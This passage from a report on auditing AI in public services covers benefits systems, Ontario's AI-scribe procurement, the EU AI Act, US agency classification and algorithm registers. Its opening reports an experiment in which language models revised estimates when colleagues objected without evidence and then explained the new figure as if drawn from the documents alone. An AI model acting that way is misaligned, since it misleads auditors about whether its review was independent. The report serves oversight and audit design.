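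Wang concludes that the models distinguished between people with and without a stake in the outcome. When the partner mentioned a promotion or the finance director mentioned a job, the models changed their estimates less and often described the hinted reward as a threat to their independence. This effect may have come partly from the praise in the same messages. For a benefits office, these results suggest that obvious attempts at improper influence may be less of a problem than ordinary disagreements with colleagues.

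The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus gave way almost only when someone pushed them towards the more cautious accounting estimate, while most of the other models gave way in both directions. It isn't clear what this implies for benefits, because models might differ on whether the cautious choice is to protect public money or a claimant's income. A department would have to test models with objections both to refusals and to sound recommendations.

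The experiment measured changes in estimates, so applying it to refusals is an inference. When a model changed its estimate after a person objected, its explanation usually justified the new figure from the case documents and did not mention the person. An auditor who saw only the final explanation would think that the model and the reviewer had reached the same view independently. This problem applies to any system in which a person and a language model are supposed to check each other. In the benefits example, the file would contain a recommendation to suspend and a caseworker's approval, although both came from the caseworker.

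Wang proposes instructing the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, not a reason to revise its answer, but has not tested this. The system should also keep a record of the whole exchange. A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because some refusals are wrong and officials often know things the software does not. The models in the experiment could respond to evidence. When the initial file included documents supporting the company's explanation, all but one of the set-ups gave estimates significantly closer to the company's figure.

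An auditor can test for both faults with pairs of messages about the same refusal. In one message the official only says she disagrees, and in the other she adds a fact that resolves the case, such as a record that the claimant received the letter, was well enough to reply and chose not to. The model should maintain its refusal after the first message and withdraw it after the second. If it withdraws 90% of refusals when it receives the fact and 60% when it receives only the objection, the fact accounts for only 30 percentage points. The auditor should also include some false claims that contradict the file, because an official can overrule a model that accepts any new statement as evidence almost as easily as one that needs no evidence. Where the refusal comes from a fixed rule in ordinary code, arguing has no effect, and an official who disagrees has to correct the record or take responsibility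 for the decision herself.

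## What do public auditors and the law ask for?

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far. Public auditors are well placed to check whether a system refuses harmful recommendations, because they can demand records that researchers rarely see, such as a department's internal logs or a supplier's bid. But their audits of AI have mostly examined policies, procurement and paperwork. Auditors for New York City's Comptroller went a little further by asking the MyCity chatbot the same question twice and comparing the answers.

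### Ontario's medical note-takers

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the province approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors act on these notes, so errors in them can harm patients.

Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran their software on the recordings and sent back the notes it produced. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health assessed the notes. The Auditor General reviewed the assessors' comments but did not run a separate test.

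| Fault in the notes | Approved suppliers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed such details in both notes | 6 |

Every approved supplier's software made at least one of these kinds of error. Some notes included steps in the treatment plan, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy, that nobody in the recording had mentioned. Others included "no masses found", although the recordings contained nothing about masses. A doctor who later relied on such a note might skip an examination that the patient needed.

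These results show that errors were common across the products, but two recordings are weak evidence about any one product. By the formula given earlier for tests without an error, a scribe that got the drug right both times could still get it wrong in up to 78% of consultations. The test may also have overstated the products' accuracy. Suppliers signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but they produced them offline, so they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

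The test measured accuracy, which is related to refusal but different from it. If a cough obscures the name of a drug, a good scribe abstains by leaving a gap and prompting the doctor to fill it. The audit doesn't report whether any scribe did this. Supply Ontario could have tested for it with little extra work by adding two recordings, one with an inaudible drug name and one in which the doctor considers a blood test but decides against it.

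Even the errors that the assessors found had little effect on which suppliers won approval. Bidders needed 371 points out of 530. Accuracy was worth 20 points (4%), while presence in Ontario, including local partnerships and the location of headquarters, was worth 159 (30%). No criterion had a minimum score, so a bidder with no points for accuracy, security or bias controls could still have scored 407. A bidder with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to reach 371. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

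The Auditor General recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security and bias. Supply Ontario disagreed, saying the combined weight of its mandatory requirements and scored criteria was appropriate, but suppliers met the mandatory requirements by declaring that they complied. Supply Ontario agreed to consider live demonstrations and to set minimum scores in future, though in its reply it mentioned minimum scores only as a way to emphasise security and privacy.

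Two Ontario family doctors who research health technology argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that this reliance on suppliers' own statements was the audit's most important finding. Eleven of the 20 suppliers provided no independent security report or certification. Suppliers had to describe their processes for addressing bias but did not have to submit test results, even though the software might misunderstand some accents. Doctors had nevertheless been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions.

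### Evidence that doctors check the notes

Ontario relies on doctors to catch AI scribes' mistakes. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the software does not require them to confirm that they have. The Auditor General recommended making this confirmation mandatory, and Supply Ontario agreed to find out whether that is feasible for future purchases.

A confirmation would show only that a doctor clicked a button. To show that review protects patients, an auditor would need to compare what people said in the consultation, the software's draft and the note the doctor approved. Suppose an auditor has all three for 1,000 consultations and finds the wrong drug in 30 drafts. If doctors corrected 27 of them, their review stopped 90% of these errors. The auditor should also count the notes in which a doctor replaced a correct drug with a wrong one.

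The drafts and final notes alone would be less informative. If doctors changed 300 of the 1,000 drafts, they might have corrected serious errors or only adjusted the style. But if they almost never changed a drug name, and the software had got drugs wrong during procurement, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the review. Recordings would settle the question, but they contain intimate details, so the auditor would probably have to ask patients for permission to keep a random sample.

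The same audit found weak testing of Ontario's Document Verification Service, which will use facial recognition to let people register for online government services. The province expects these to include social assistance, so if the software fails to recognise someone, it could delay help that the person is due. One of the supplier's test reports covered 214 people and described that group as too small. If a minority made up 5% of the group, it would have had about 11 members. Even if the software recognised all 11, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 24% for that minority. The ministry responsible did not challenge the reports. It has since told the Auditor General that it will introduce the service in phases, test it with diverse users and let people use other channels, such as going in person.

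### What European auditors asked

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) has a wider scope but less information about how individual systems behave. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve members of EUROSAI, the European association of national audit offices, examined how well prepared their governments were for AI. Israel's office led the audit, which used 92 questions on nine topics, including budgets, regulation, security and skills.

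Some of the questions come close to refusal. One asks whether developers must check public systems for bias before deployment, and another asks which indicators governments use to judge a project. But none asks how often a system withholds a harmful recommendation, how often it withholds a sound one or how often officials reject its output. The answers therefore describe the controls that governments say they have:

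- 22% of the countries that answered require a bias audit before deployment.
- 44% have a way to monitor and evaluate the results of AI projects.
- 33% use accuracy or model performance, which includes error rates, to judge projects, while 83% use productivity or efficiency.
- 17% explicitly mentioned human oversight as a way to deal with ethical risks such as bias.

Few countries answered each question. The 22% is two countries out of nine, and the 17% is one out of six. The question about ethical risks was also open-ended, so a country that did not mention human oversight may still require it.

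The answers on productivity show why an auditor should ask for measurements. Seven of nine countries reported that AI had made their public sector more productive, but only 44% had a way to evaluate projects. If the same nine countries answered both questions, at least three reported gains without having a way to evaluate projects. Claims that a system is safe or that staff supervise it could be just as poorly supported.

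Some governments don't have a reliable list of their AI systems. Only half of the governments that answered had surveyed where their public bodies use AI. Estonia's audit office found that an official list of 130 AI projects did not cover recent developments and that, according to experts, many of the listed projects were not AI. An auditor who draws a sample from such a list could miss the systems that do the most harm.

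### Questions for audit committees

In Britain, each public body has an audit and risk assurance committee, which checks how managers control risks. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) suggests what these committees should ask. Several of its questions bear on refusal:

- Do measures exist to prevent harmful outputs, such as bias, misinformation and toxicity?
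- Is there a robust testing regime, with a plan and resources?
- Does the organisation know how it will decide, on the evidence, whether to stop, expand or redesign a pilot?
- Who is accountable for safe use, including when AI comes inside another company's product?
- Is the organisation identifying and reducing the risk that staff rely too much on automation?

These are sensible opening questions, but managers can answer most of them without reporting any error rates. For example, if the committee asked about harmful outputs, the managers of GOV.UK Chat could truthfully cite the 508 blocked attempts to trick it, and the committee would learn nothing about the system's answers to ordinary questions.

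A committee could follow up by asking how many harmful recommendations the test included, how many the system let through and how many legitimate requests it refused. The question about pilots is the most useful of the five if managers must answer it before the pilot starts. They could state, for instance, that they will stop the pilot if more than 2% of its recommendations turn out to be wrongful. If they answer later, they can look at the results and then decide that these are good enough.

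### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Three of its articles are directly relevant to refusal.

**Article 9** requires a system for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Before release, the provider (usually the developer) must test the AI system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance. The Act does not name the metrics, so a provider could choose overall accuracy rather than the rate of missed refusals.

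The European Commission's *Article 14* covers human oversight. It requires a system's design to enable the people who supervise it to interpret its output correctly and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

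Article 14 gives an official the power to refuse a harmful recommendation, but doesn't ensure that the official uses it well. The south office's software, for example, could fully comply with Article 14 even though the staff's overrides were no better than chance. An auditor therefore has to measure the override gap as well as check that the button works.

**Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the system's level of accuracy in the instructions. Software can have high overall accuracy even if it never refuses. If 50 of 1,000 drafted suspensions are wrongful, software that issues all 1,000 is right 95% of the time but stops none of the 50. A buyer should therefore ask for separate error rates for wrongful and sound drafts.

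These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as the National Law Review reports. Software that scores benefit claims would normally count as stand-alone. For high-risk AI embedded in other products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Until the duties apply, a public body that wants the same protection can write it into its contracts.

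### How classification decides what gets tested

American federal agencies already have comparable duties under an April 2025 memo issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memo applies to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them for harm and train the staff who use them. Where appropriate, agencies must also give people affected by a decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

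An agency that decides a use is not high-impact avoids these requirements. The memo presumes that certain kinds of use are high-impact, but officials may decide that a particular system does not meet the definition if they track these decisions. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* shows how much these decisions vary between departments.

| Department or agency | Share of listed AI uses classed as high-impact, 2025 |
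|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 0.4% (2 of nearly 450) |
| NASA | 0.2% (1 of 425) |

NASA's low figure is understandable, since few of its systems make decisions about members of the public. But HHS runs health and child-welfare programmes. Its two high-impact uses were not yet in operation, and the four uses it had marked for extra safeguards in 2024 no longer had that status. FedScoop could not establish whether HHS had misclassified any uses, and the department did not answer its questions.

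One of the systems handles reports about the safety of children who have left the care of the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which looks after children who arrive without a parent. The office received hundreds of these reports a day and had a backlog. In 2024, HHS said the software would extract information from the reports and recommend which ones staff should handle first. A very similar entry for 2025 lists extracting information and checking that forms are complete, but not setting priorities. HHS presumed this use was high-impact, then decided it was not, because the software was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and its output was not a principal basis for a decision.

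If the software no longer ranks the reports, a lower classification is easier to defend. But extracting information from them can also cause harm. Suppose a report says on its second page that an adult has threatened the child, and the software leaves this out of the summary. A busy official may close the case without knowing there was anything to refuse. Whether the summary is a principal basis for the decision depends on how often staff read the full report, which HHS could measure from its computer logs. It could also have someone compare a random sample of summaries with the original reports.

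The memo requires an agency to test a system before deployment only if the agency has already decided that the system has a serious effect on people, but the testing could show whether it does. An auditor should therefore include in any sample some systems that agencies classified as low-impact, starting with those they first presumed to be high-impact.

The EU's rules also leave room for judgement. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, so it may not cover software that just follows rules written by people. Such rules can do great harm, as they did when Michigan used averaged wages.

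### What algorithm registers say about human review

An algorithm register is a public list of the software that a government uses. In Britain, a standard requires central government bodies to publish records of their algorithmic tools, and many Dutch cities keep their own registers. A register could help outsiders find systems worth auditing, but its statements about human review are often hard to check.

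de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied the register of one Dutch city, which they do not name. It lists 18 systems in use. They concentrated on Avola, which applies the written rules on welfare to help caseworkers decide who is eligible, and which the city labels high-risk. Eight people took part in the study: four from the city's staff, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

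According to the register, Avola makes no decisions automatically and a caseworker has the final say. One participant objected that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. A caseworker who departs from Avola's recommendation may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff check. This requirement could prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, even when the recommendation is wrong. A fairer check would also examine a random sample of cases in which the caseworker agreed.

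The register also has a "Yes" beside two assessments, one of data protection and one of fundamental rights, but gives none of their findings. The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, and they found no evidence in it that Avola violated anyone's rights. But the form included a question about how the city measured errors, and the answer was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without a number, nobody outside the city can tell whether errors are rare or staff seldom look for them. Complaints might reveal a pattern, but the city sends each one to the caseworker handling the case, and de Troya and colleagues suggest that nobody may be analysing them together.

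The study is small, and its accounts of how Avola might wrongly deny someone a benefit are hypothetical. Its observations about missing information are stronger, because anyone can check them against the register. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors had already found it unclear whom that city's register was meant to inform. Registers may still help inside an organisation, because officials have to take stock of their systems to fill in the entries. Registers would be more useful to outsiders if each entry gave the number of recommendations, the number that staff rejected and the results of the latest independent check.

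### The records an auditor needs

An auditor can test whether a system refuses harmful recommendations only if the department has kept the right evidence. Some of that evidence will be lost unless someone arranges to save it. The software may discard blocked drafts, and the supplier may hold the logs. Before signing the contract, the department should therefore decide what it will keep, for how long, and what access auditors will have. For a system that recommends suspending benefits, the auditor would need the following records.

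| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A full list of systems, with the reason for each risk classification | Has a harmful system escaped testing because someone classed it as low-risk? |
| Bids, procurement scores and supplier test results | Did the department buy the system despite known errors? |
| Every version of the refusal criteria, with the law or policy behind each one | Which harms should the system refuse to recommend, and on what date did each criterion apply? |
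| The information that the system had about each claimant at the time | Could it have known about the hospital stay? |
| Blocked drafts as well as issued ones | What did the system refuse, and were those refusals right? |
| The score, threshold and model version for each draft | Why did the system issue or refuse this draft, and would another threshold have changed the result? |
| All test cases and results, including failures and matched pairs | Do refusals follow harm or surface features? |
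| A dated log of updates to the model, its instructions and its data sources | Do the earlier test results still apply? |
| The official's decision and reasons, and a log of the documents the official opened | Did the official check the evidence or simply accept the recommendation? |
| The original draft, the final letter and every change between them | Did human review correct errors of substance or only the wording? |
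| Independent re-reviews of random samples of blocked, followed and overridden recommendations | How many harmful recommendations got through, and how many sound ones did the system or an official refuse? |
| Complaints and appeals, each linked to the recommendation behind it | Does the same fault keep harming people? |
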